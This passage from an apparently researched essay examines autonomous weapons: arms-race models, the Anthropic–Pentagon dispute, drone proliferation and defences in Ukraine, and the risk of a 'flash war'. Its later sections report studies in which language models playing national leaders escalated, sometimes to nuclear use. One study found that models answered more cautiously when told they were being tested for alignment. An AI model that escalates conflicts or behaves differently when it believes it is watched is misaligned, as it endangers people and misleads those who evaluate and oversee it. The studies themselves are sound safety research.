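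With two teams, the result depends on the size of the leader's lead, d, and the enmity between the teams, e. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It would then have a chance of about s − d of winning safely, which is worth 1 to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth 1 − e to the follower. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as s − d is no greater than (1 − e)s, which means that s is no greater than d/e. When the teams know each other's skill, the leader therefore settles on a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

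If the leading team is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and there is an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when there are more teams or when teams know more about each other's abilities.

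Unlike this imaginary AI, no single drone would win everything, and a team that falls behind can catch up next month. A disaster in the model is equally bad for everyone, while a faulty drone may harm its owner first, which gives the owner more reason to test it. But the owner has less reason to test for harm to other people, such as foreign civilians. The model is more useful for showing how caution can break down than for estimating how likely that is with drones.

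Pentagon leaders have been trying to move faster. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September because the system for buying weapons was not keeping up with technology (Oliverio (2026), *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). In November he issued a memo to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for the new command (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). People working to a deadline are more likely to cut the tests that take longest, though none of this proves that the Pentagon is skipping tests, since an approval process can be slow for reasons unrelated to safety.

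Some general arguments that AI will spread slowly do not apply to autonomous weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, partly because organisations are slow to trust it with tasks where mistakes are dangerous. But they leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. Their reasoning may still apply to an army's payroll or maintenance. On the battlefield, many of the things that slow civilian adoption, such as regulation and lawsuits, are weaker or absent, and an army that adopts AI too late can lose the war.

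### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, tried to limit how the US military used its AI model, Claude. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was one of four AI companies that had won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, and the military was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

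Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave reliability as his main reason for refusing to support autonomous weapons. He wrote that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and lack the critical judgement of professional troops. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, and said that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making them more reliable.

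Amodei's objection is narrower than the one Ganascia and colleagues made, because it concerns large general-purpose models. The software that steers a drone towards a tank is small and does one job. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that large language models would currently add much to an autonomous weapon, and point out that such models would need far more testing. The Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the Pentagon was using Claude or any comparable model inside autonomous weapons. So even if Amodei is right, the drones now in service could keep spreading.

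The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that Michael also worried the company might disable its software during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". In this case the military's desire for control worked against a restriction on autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon wanted to decide for itself when a machine was ready. Critics of the arms-race warning count on that same desire to slow adoption.

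Anthropic refused to give way, and in March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The courts have split over the designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of them and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record in support of its actions "slim".

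An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Earlier in the case, the court had been reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

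The dispute shows that a company's caution does little to slow adoption when the customer is in a hurry and can turn to other suppliers. Karen Henderson, the judge who dissented in September, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Nothing in the dispute shows that the Pentagon was about to put Claude in charge of a weapon, and the department's own directive would still require testing and senior approval.

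## How easily autonomous weapons spread

Caution at the Pentagon would not slow a militia that builds its own drones. The 2015 letter predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". For that to happen, people outside the major armies would have to be able to make, copy or buy them in large numbers, and the weapons would have to get past the defences they met.

### Why the weapons might be easy to get

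Altmann and Sauer argued in 2017 that many of the parts for autonomous weapons would come from civilian industry. Their example is lidar, a sensor that uses laser light to give a self-driving car an all-round picture of its surroundings. Lidar had become smaller and tougher, and its price had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Carmakers wanted these improvements for self-driving cars, but armies can buy the same sensors.

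Making a remote-controlled armed drone autonomous is mostly a matter of software. Altmann and Sauer wrote that the difference between remote control and autonomy in such a drone might be a checkbox on a screen. They thought engineers could already make the drone fire by itself whenever a simple program recognised a pattern. They therefore expected that any country developing armed drones could also obtain autonomous weapons of some military value. The number of countries developing armed drones had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016.

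Export controls can do little to stop the hardware from spreading either. A small drone needs a motor, a battery, a camera and a computer, and millions of people buy those for harmless reasons.

Altmann and Sauer accept that a sophisticated autonomous weapon would still be hard to make, because it would have to be as reliable as a tank or a combat aircraft and survive against an advanced enemy. But less scrupulous users can skip most of that work and manage with something "quick and dirty". The crudest autonomous weapons are also very old. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted in Al-Monitor, observed that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it.

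Russell (2022), in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, argued that open-source AI and light onboard computers already allow people to turn a photography drone into an autonomous weapon. He thought that once somebody has adapted the software, it will inevitably spread around the world. He is probably right about the software, but anyone who copies it still has to obtain explosives and, for a large attack, many drones to carry them.

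### Whether a race and cheap spread can both happen

Ganascia and colleagues called a great-power race and Kalashnikov-style spread "jointly implausible", since weapons that only major powers can afford to develop would not quickly become cheap. This confuses the cost of developing a weapon with the cost of copying it. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on targeting software for drones that each cost $1,000 to build. Anyone who steals the software can then make a drone for $1,000. The Kalashnikov itself came from a major military power, and rebels still acquired it.

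Few states have nuclear weapons because they are expensive to copy as well as to develop. A state that stole the complete design of a bomb would still have to obtain enriched uranium or plutonium for every bomb it built. Ganascia and colleagues' comparison with the "nuclear club" therefore holds only for weapons that each require something scarce.

Their argument also depends on major powers doing most of the development, an assumption they partly withdrew. They wrote that military suppliers led in information technology until at least the late 1970s, but that civilian technology is now ahead. They also accepted that others might easily copy some weapons once a military power had pioneered them.

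Companies have taken the lead in several cases in the war in Ukraine. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded Perennial Autonomy, a military start-up that The Insider's *General AI* (2026) counts among the key players in the use of AI at the Ukrainian front. A Ukrainian company's AI targeting module came third in a NATO contest on attacking airfields (Mukhina, *Ukrainian AI targeting module placed third among 60-plus entries in NATO contest*, 2026). Another company, TENCORE, is moving towards mass production of an add-on autonomy module for ground robots (Militarnyi, *TENCORE's Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs*, 2026). An add-on like this makes a robot an autonomous weapon only if it also picks targets, but it shows that a small firm can sell autonomy as a component.

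Ganascia and colleagues also conceded that if the technology were cheap enough to spread widely, the major powers would have a strong incentive to stay "a step ahead" to protect their populations. This works against their argument, because cheap spread would then be a reason for the great powers to race. The predictions of wide spread and a great-power race are compatible, and each could make the other more likely.

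Skeptics still have a point that the best weapons may remain expensive for decades, as stealth aircraft have, and that a militia would get only crude ones. Large-scale production isn't easy even for a rich state. A US plan to deploy thousands of inexpensive drones fell short of expectations, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*.

Drones also become obsolete much faster than rifles. A Kalashnikov from the 1970s still fires, but a drone with last year's software may be useless against an army that has since changed its defences. An armed group with stolen drones would need engineers to keep them up to date. The need for updates is less of an obstacle to attacks on civilians, who have few defences.

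### The *Slaughterbots* exchange

In November 2017 campaigners for a ban released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny drones that recognise faces, fly up to people's heads and set off a small explosive charge. In the film, terrorists get hold of the drones and commit mass killings around the world. Stuart Russell asks viewers for their support at the end. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to *Drone Swarms*, a US government publication.

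Paul Scharre answered it a month later in an engineering magazine. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film worked very well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he rejected:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny killer drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
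- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these assumptions questionable at best. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and net small drones, and he thought "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the ones in the film.

However, he didn't think anyone could keep the underlying technology from terrorists. The means of turning a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon were "already too ubiquitous to stop", much as governments cannot stop terrorists from driving cars into crowds. But he doubted that terrorists could get good drones in large numbers and use them together.

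Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied, and *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces much of their answer. They argued that autonomy removes the limit on how many drones a few people can launch, because the drones need no supervision. By "scalable weapons of mass destruction" they meant that even if each drone killed only one person, a few people could launch enough of them to kill many.

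Russell and his co-authors pointed out that factories were already mass-producing the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan, and that it came with a launcher for several at once. The Switchblade still needed a radio link, but the Pentagon was developing drones that could hunt for targets in groups with only occasional contact. In 2016, three American fighters had released a swarm of 103 unarmed micro-drones. Russell and his co-authors expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller, cheaper and far more numerous.

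They thought mass-produced killer drones would probably cost less to buy than AK-47s and much less to use, since nobody has to train, feed or transport a soldier for each one. They considered Islamic State's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion enough to buy millions of drones. To buy that many, the group would have to pay less than $1,000 for each, spend nearly its whole budget on them, and find a seller with millions in stock.

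They used the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941, as an example of defences. The British had every reason to develop countermeasures quickly. Yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties against major cities, their countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, slightly worse than at the start.

In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) conceded that armed groups had recently attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and a Saudi oil tanker with three remote-controlled boats. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomous drones, and eventually swarms, but thought it unlikely that such groups would reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. He observed that he and his critics agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how people and institutions would respond.

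Russell and Scharre are closer on production than their exchange suggests. Russell later told Breaking Defense that, according to his colleagues, students could build a drone that enters a building, finds a particular person and kills them "as a class project". He accepted that no spy agency could catch everyone who makes a few. He said the barrier to a mass attack is mass production, which he wanted a treaty to prevent. Scharre's confidence depends on the same barrier. They disagree about whether governments will build millions of these weapons if there is no ban, and whether governments could then keep them off the black market, which they failed to do with assault rifles.

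Choussat (2026) warns that drones will be able to threaten civilians long before they can destroy well-protected military targets, because threatening a person only requires finding and following them. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, one participant objected that a $500 drone which maims one person is a poor way to kill people at random. The participant argued that a rifle or a truck would be simpler, and that attacks on water supplies could do far more harm.

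That is a strong objection to the idea that terrorists would choose drones for random killing, but it is much weaker for assassination. According to Futurism's *Toy Terminators*, Tegmark told an interviewer that drug cartels would want a drone that can fly through a judge's bedroom window while the bodyguards stand outside. A cartel would need only one working drone, and the killer could be far away. Extinction would take an enormous number. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* includes a price below $1 per drone among the conditions for a global catastrophe, 500 times less than the figure in the LessWrong discussion.

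### Who has drones, and who has autonomous ones

Drones in general have spread very fast. The Cipher Brief's *The cat and mouse game of preventing drone nightmares* puts the number of countries with military drones at 113, up from 58 a decade earlier, and cites an estimate that 65 armed groups have sophisticated drone weapons. Most military drones have a pilot or fly to coordinates entered before launch. The figures show how many countries and groups might be able to add autonomy, but nobody publishes a reliable count of how many have done so.

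The better-documented weapons that choose their own targets, such as Israel's Harpy and, reportedly, Russia's V2U, belong to states. The evidence that such weapons have spread more widely is weaker. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* reports that Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said China was already exporting autonomous weapons to the Middle East. But he was describing a rival's exports, and a manufacturer may advertise autonomy that buyers don't use. Futurism cites an NPR report that drones without human operators took part in fighting in Libya, but a press report of this kind cannot establish whether a person had picked the targets beforehand.

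Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Those rates equal about 110,000 and 365,000 a year. Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them, but factories that can build them could also build autonomous ones.

Few armed groups could match this output or hide the factories, but they could buy drones that thieves or corrupt officials had diverted. One day's production of 300 drones would give the buyers 23 times as many as the attackers of the Russian base in Syria had, and the drones would probably be better.

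### How the defences have fared

Ukraine is also the best place to test Scharre's confidence in countermeasures. Its forces neutralised more than 43,000 small battlefield drones in October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). The ministry doesn't give the number that got through, so the figure doesn't show how well the defences worked.

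The record is clearer for the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Russia now uses a faster, jet-powered version as well as the older propeller version. Ukraine has reportedly stopped a growing share of the jets. About a third evaded interception in October (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77% of them and neutralised 91% of other Russian drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). By early December, it was shooting down about 80% of the jets (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

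These figures come from one side in the war, but that side does not appear complacent. Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation for us".

The percentages also make the improvement look larger than it was. Ukraine shot down 2,688 jet Shaheds in October. If a third evaded interception, Russia must have launched about 4,000 that month, and about 300 a week got through. In the week Vivdych describes, 255 were not shot down, so Russia launched about 1,100. The share that got through fell by nearly a third, but the number fell by only about a sixth because Russia was launching more. One week is a small sample, but this is how Russell and his co-authors expected scale to work against defences.

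Russia also seems to have moved towards jet drones, which are harder to stop. In October Ukraine shot down many more older drones and decoys (4,455) than jet drones. Vivdych's figures for late November imply that Russia launched more jet drones than all other types combined, which numbered about 800.

Russia and Ukraine keep adapting to each other. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine developed interceptor drones as Russia stepped up its attacks. Fibre-optic drones, which trail a long cable back to the pilot, are immune to radio jamming. According to Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026), someone in Ukraine responded by testing a spinning length of razor wire to cut the cables on the ground, an idea that is simple but perhaps impractical.

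Almost none of this evidence comes from drones that choose their own targets. Autonomy would make some defences less useful and leave others much as they are.

| Defence | Against a drone with a pilot | Against a drone that chooses its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the radio link | Often works, unless the drone uses a cable | Little use, because the drone can carry on alone |
| Nets, fences and chicken wire | Can block or entangle it | The same |
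| Guns, missiles and interceptor drones | Destroy it if they hit | The same |
| Misleading markings, such as reflective tape | The pilot may see through them | Can fool some recognition software |

Defenders would be worse off without jamming, which is cheap and can protect a wide area, while a gun has to hit each drone separately. But the Ukrainian defence ministry also credits aircraft, missile units, mobile gun teams and drone operators with destroying air targets, and all of them could still work against an autonomous drone.

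Livingstone (2026) reported in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* that the interceptors cost about $1,000 each. The report came after the United States and its allies had used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days. Against the $100,000 drone that worries the Pentagon's drone office, the defender could miss many times and still spend less than the attacker. But if half the interceptors miss against $500 drones, the defender spends $2,000 for each drone destroyed, four times what the attacker paid. The interceptors therefore help most against large, long-range drones and least against the small ones in *Slaughterbots*.

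Scharre was right that countermeasures would improve, and the comparison with the Blitz was too pessimistic. If 1,000 drones attacked a city, defences that stopped 1.5% would let 985 through, while defences that stopped 80% would let through 200. But 200 is still a lot if each drone is targeting a person. Ukraine also needed years of practice, with the whole country on alert, to reach 80%. A city at peace has no such defences around its schools and stations. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher whose company develops low-cost autonomous drones, called anti-drone defence "a hard research problem" and urged governments to pay for the research before they need the results.

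The Kalashnikov prediction is therefore partly right. Many states and some armed groups can obtain crude autonomous drones, and their spread will be hard to stop with export controls. But autonomous weapons are not yet as common as assault rifles, and a group that wants thousands of them still needs a state's factories.

### What spread means for control

The Kalashnikov reached rebels and criminals worldwide, but its spread did not force the great powers into an endless race to build more rifles. Cheap autonomous drones could spread in much the same way. They might push the major powers to stay ahead, as Ganascia and colleagues suggested, but defences against drones could be enough to keep those powers ahead.

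The spread of autonomous weapons also does not mean that machines will start wars against their owners' wishes. If a militia sends 20 autonomous drones to attack a barracks, the soldiers inside are in serious danger, but the militia's leaders chose to attack and are still in charge of what they started.

As autonomous weapons spread, control could fail in more places. Altmann and Sauer describe how these weapons could provoke each other, which requires both sides to have them. Ten states with autonomous weapons form 45 pairs, and 20 states form 190. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, but some will share a disputed border, and newer owners may have less money for testing.

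Russell and his co-authors warned that autonomous weapons would shift power from states, which treaties and trade restrain to some extent, to armed groups without such ties. An autonomous drone also needs no radio signal that investigators could trace to a pilot. A government that cannot tell who launched an attack may retaliate against the wrong neighbour, even if every drone did what its owner intended.

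## Whether combat at machine speed could escape human control

A government that cannot trace an attack still has time to decide how to respond. Many strategists worry more about a clash between two autonomous forces that escalates before either government has decided anything. Some call this a "flash war". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a think-tank study of AI and deterrence, reports that this risk appears in multiple accounts of AI and warfare.

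### How the feared sequence would run

Robert Work asked how to respond to a rival whose machines decide faster but worse. If each side automates to keep up, combat could eventually become too fast for humans to make the decisions. Some Chinese scholars call that point a battlefield "singularity", according to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, and American writers call it "hyperwar". Political leaders would then be in charge of forces that act faster than anyone can give them orders.

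Next, two such forces meet during a crisis, as the two swarms do in Altmann and Sauer's example. Each risks losing its drones unless it dodges or shoots back at once. In the example, one swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, but a sudden manoeuvre by the other side or a malfunction could also trigger a reaction. Even if both systems had passed every test their owners gave them, nobody could have tested this encounter in advance, because militaries don't share their software with enemies.

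How far the fighting grows then depends on how strongly each side's software reacts. Suppose that each swarm launches an average of 1.2 attack drones for every drone it classifies as attacking, and takes two seconds to do so. One mistaken launch leads to 1.2 more, then 1.44, then 1.73. After a minute the two sides have launched about 1,400 drones, and an officer who needs two minutes to work out what is happening is too late. If each swarm launches only 0.8 drones in reply, the exchange ends after about five launches in total. The numbers are invented, but the threshold is the same as in Richardson's equations. Fighting grows if the product of the two sides' reactions is more than one.

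No publicly known war has started this way. Both armies in Ukraine use huge numbers of drones, but Scharre told Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still controlled most of them remotely and that they did not really work together. The war there also can't be used to test whether machines could start one, because it was already under way when drones arrived at the front in large numbers. Scharre thinks fighting between swarms will probably take several decades to become the normal form of combat.

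### Two accidents in markets

Since there are no military cases, people who fear a flash war often point to computer programs that trade with each other. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers used pricing programs that reacted to each other.

This can happen without a fault in either program. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than the other, to get the sale, while the other always charges 25% more than the first. Each rule might make sense alone, but together they raise the price by nearly 24% each time both programs update. After 58 rounds of updates, a $100 book costs more than $23 million.

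Altmann and Sauer use the textbook as evidence that runaway interactions between algorithms already occur regularly. It is good evidence of that, but not of a problem with speed. The price took weeks to climb, and a seller could have stopped it at any point, but the power to intervene is not much use unless someone is paying attention. One seller eventually did stop it, before anybody had bought the book at that price.

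On 6 May 2010, share prices in New York collapsed in what became known as the "flash crash". High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within milliseconds, played an essential part. Altmann and Sauer write that automatic "circuit breakers" then suspended high-speed trading and kept the collapse from going further. The authorities have since improved these safeguards, but smaller crashes and interventions were still happening every day in 2017, when Altmann and Sauer were writing.

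Fighting at machine speed looks harder to stop and to undo than trading at machine speed. A market regulator can halt all trading at once, so nobody loses by stopping. States have no such authority above them and would have to agree on a pause among themselves. If only one side stops shooting, the other may destroy it. An exchange can also cancel a mistaken trade afterwards, but a military cannot reverse the sinking of a ship.

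In another respect the comparison exaggerates the danger. A program can send any number of trades, because each is just a message, but an attack drone can usually attack only once. The market cases are therefore a poor guide to how large a battle between machines would become, though they do support the idea that two sensible programs can produce a result that neither owner wanted.

### The false alarm of 1983

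The best-known argument for keeping people in the decision rests on a Soviet false alarm. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen, as the World Economic Forum (2018) describes it. The early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were coming. Protocol required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack to his superiors. But he had a "funny feeling" about it and reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with just five missiles, so he correctly reported a malfunction.

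Petrov reasoned partly from how a country would sensibly begin a nuclear war, which was not in the satellite data. It would be hard to train a program to make the same judgement. As *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out, there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to use simulated ones. Scharre adds that nobody could properly test the result. Engineers can't test a warning system on a real surprise attack the way they can test an autonomous car on real roads.

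The United States and the Soviet Union each received several false warnings of nuclear attack, including Petrov's and one that came after somebody accidentally loaded a training tape into an early-warning system. Each time, people checked again and held back. They had time to do so because an intercontinental missile takes up to half an hour to arrive and a bomber takes hours.

Petrov's job was to pass on a warning, and his superiors might have doubted it too, so his hunch may not have been all that prevented a nuclear war, though the story is sometimes told that way. People also don't always correct the machine, as when a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado. The Soviet Union also had a computer system called VRYAN, meant to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they sent in, so the agents sent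 bogus data.

The false alarms do show that delay can prevent a disaster when someone has a reason to doubt the warning and a few minutes to act on that doubt. A commander watching two swarms would probably have neither the reason nor the time.

### RAND's wargame

RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* used a wargame with human players to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect a conventional conflict. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

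This is the closest experimental support for the feared sequence, but it is limited. RAND described the work as exploratory and recommended further games with other scenarios. A wargame can reveal a way for a crisis to go wrong that its designers had overlooked, but not how likely that is, because the outcome depends partly on how fast and aggressive the designers assumed the machines would be.

To signal resolve, the players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. An opponent who sees a force switch to automatic has reason to think it will fight. But switching also makes an accident more likely, and this matters for the argument about control because in this case people chose the risk.

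### Language models as heads of state

Newer experiments have used language models in place of human players. A language model playing a head of state chooses between threats, attacks and concessions, whereas the software in a drone decides whether a shape is a tank, so these experiments can't show that two drone swarms would start a war. They are relevant because armed forces already use language models for intelligence and planning, and a leader with little time may rely on a machine's advice.

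*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight imaginary countries over 14 days, with one language model playing all eight. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, running each combination ten times, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

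All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. The scores sometimes rose by more than half in a single day, with no predictable pattern. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the runs that began without a conflict, they made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose them. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them 7% of the time, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

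Those models are long out of date, though *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models. The simulation also assumed that actions took effect without delay, so a country could invade its neighbour without first moving troops to the border.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that users can make the models escalate less with simple changes. They repeated part of an earlier experiment with a small model and ran it ten times under each condition. Making the model's answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks in those runs. They concluded that calls to restrict these models in national security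 work were premature.

But the researchers tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their goals. A government is unlikely to keep a cautious setting if it thinks the setting makes it lose.

That problem appeared in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced what it intended to do before choosing an action, which could be different. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models, which took advantage of its restraint. It became far more aggressive when the scenario set a deadline, and won six games out of eight.

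At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any. After one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Payne also built in accidents. In 86% of the games, the simulation replaced at least one of a player's actions with a more aggressive one and told only that player that it was a mistake. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. Of all these experiments, the accidents come closest to the glint of sunlight, because the opponent sees an attack and can't tell that nobody intended it. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen a large nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other, so the accidents escalated an extreme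 crisis rather than starting a war out of nothing. Payne's games also didn't test speed, because they went round by round and neither player gained anything by deciding faster.

Models looked more cautious in the largest recent test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats appeared in 8 to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

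Part of the gap between this result and Payne's arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, in which the two sides together made about 31 choices on average. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of such games would include it. A model that seems safe when it answers one question can therefore still be dangerous in a long crisis. The difference in counting doesn't account for all of Payne's 95%, so his scenarios or his models must also have made nuclear use more likely.

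The models' inconsistency is as troubling as their averages, because it makes their advice hard to predict. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). The test used multiple-choice questions with no follow-up, and no human experts answered them for comparison.

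Models may also behave better in an obvious test than they would in a command post, which is a reason to distrust all such tests. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average answer was 20.7. When he added one sentence telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values, it fell to 7.3. The chance of winning had mattered most to most models' answers, but with the extra sentence civilian casualties mattered more for most of them.

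The evidence is mixed on whether the models are more warlike than people. Payne cites an earlier experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. But NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a wargame in which the human team kept escalating while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

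### Running out of drones

The strongest reply to the fear of a flash war is that weapons run out. In the invented example above, the swarms had launched about 1,400 drones after a minute. If each side had only 500 drones within reach, the shooting would stop a few seconds sooner, because at least one side would have none left. Small drones also have short ranges and carry at most a few hundred grams of explosive, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge. To continue the war, somebody would have to bring more drones by truck, ship or aircraft, which takes hours or days. Scharre likewise says that logistics limit physical warfare.

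This is a good reason to doubt that machines could fight a whole war before people could intervene. It does not rule out a one-minute battle, which could kill many people. The leaders on both sides would then have to decide how to respond, and their decisions would determine whether the battle became a war.

Their decision might depend on what the machines had destroyed. War on the Rocks describes an experiment using nearly identical wargames in which one side shot down an aircraft. Some players learned that it was a drone and others that it had a crew. Those who had lost a drone tended to escalate less. Two governments that had lost only drones might therefore be able to call the fighting a malfunction, but that would be much harder if one of the swarms had sunk a ship with 300 sailors on board.

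Cyber weapons are a partial exception, because they need no fuel or ammunition and can copy themselves. Scharre expects AI to be adopted fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare. So far, however, people have done most of the work of adapting malware. For example, human designers wrote the successive versions of the Conficker worm as it spread across the internet. Malware that changed itself to get round each new defence would be much harder to stop.

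### Whether leaders would give up the decision

Horowitz doubts that leaders would let combat escape human control. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* he argues that many of the warnings overlook how much leaders want to stay free to control any escalation themselves. Official policy on nuclear weapons supports him. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that people will stay in control of any decision to use these weapons.

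Sometimes, though, giving up control is useful, because a threat is more believable if the side making it can't easily back out. That is presumably why RAND's players changed their settings. According to Payne, Horowitz's own experiments with Joshua Schwartz suggest that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because people have less control over it.

Fear of losing the chance to decide can have a similar effect. By most accounts, the Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to detect a nuclear attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, the system would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Even so, a government that badly wanted control over its nuclear weapons seems to have been prepared to arrange in advance to give some of it up.

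Horowitz's argument is weaker for drones, because a president has to approve a nuclear strike but a ship's captain can switch on an automatic gun. Scharre says that senior American officers strongly believe people should stay in the loop, though this is not official policy. He expects armed forces to end up doing whatever works on the battlefield. Leaders could therefore keep firm control of nuclear weapons and still lose control of a clash between drones, because they had left the settings to people much lower in the chain of command.

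### Faster warnings

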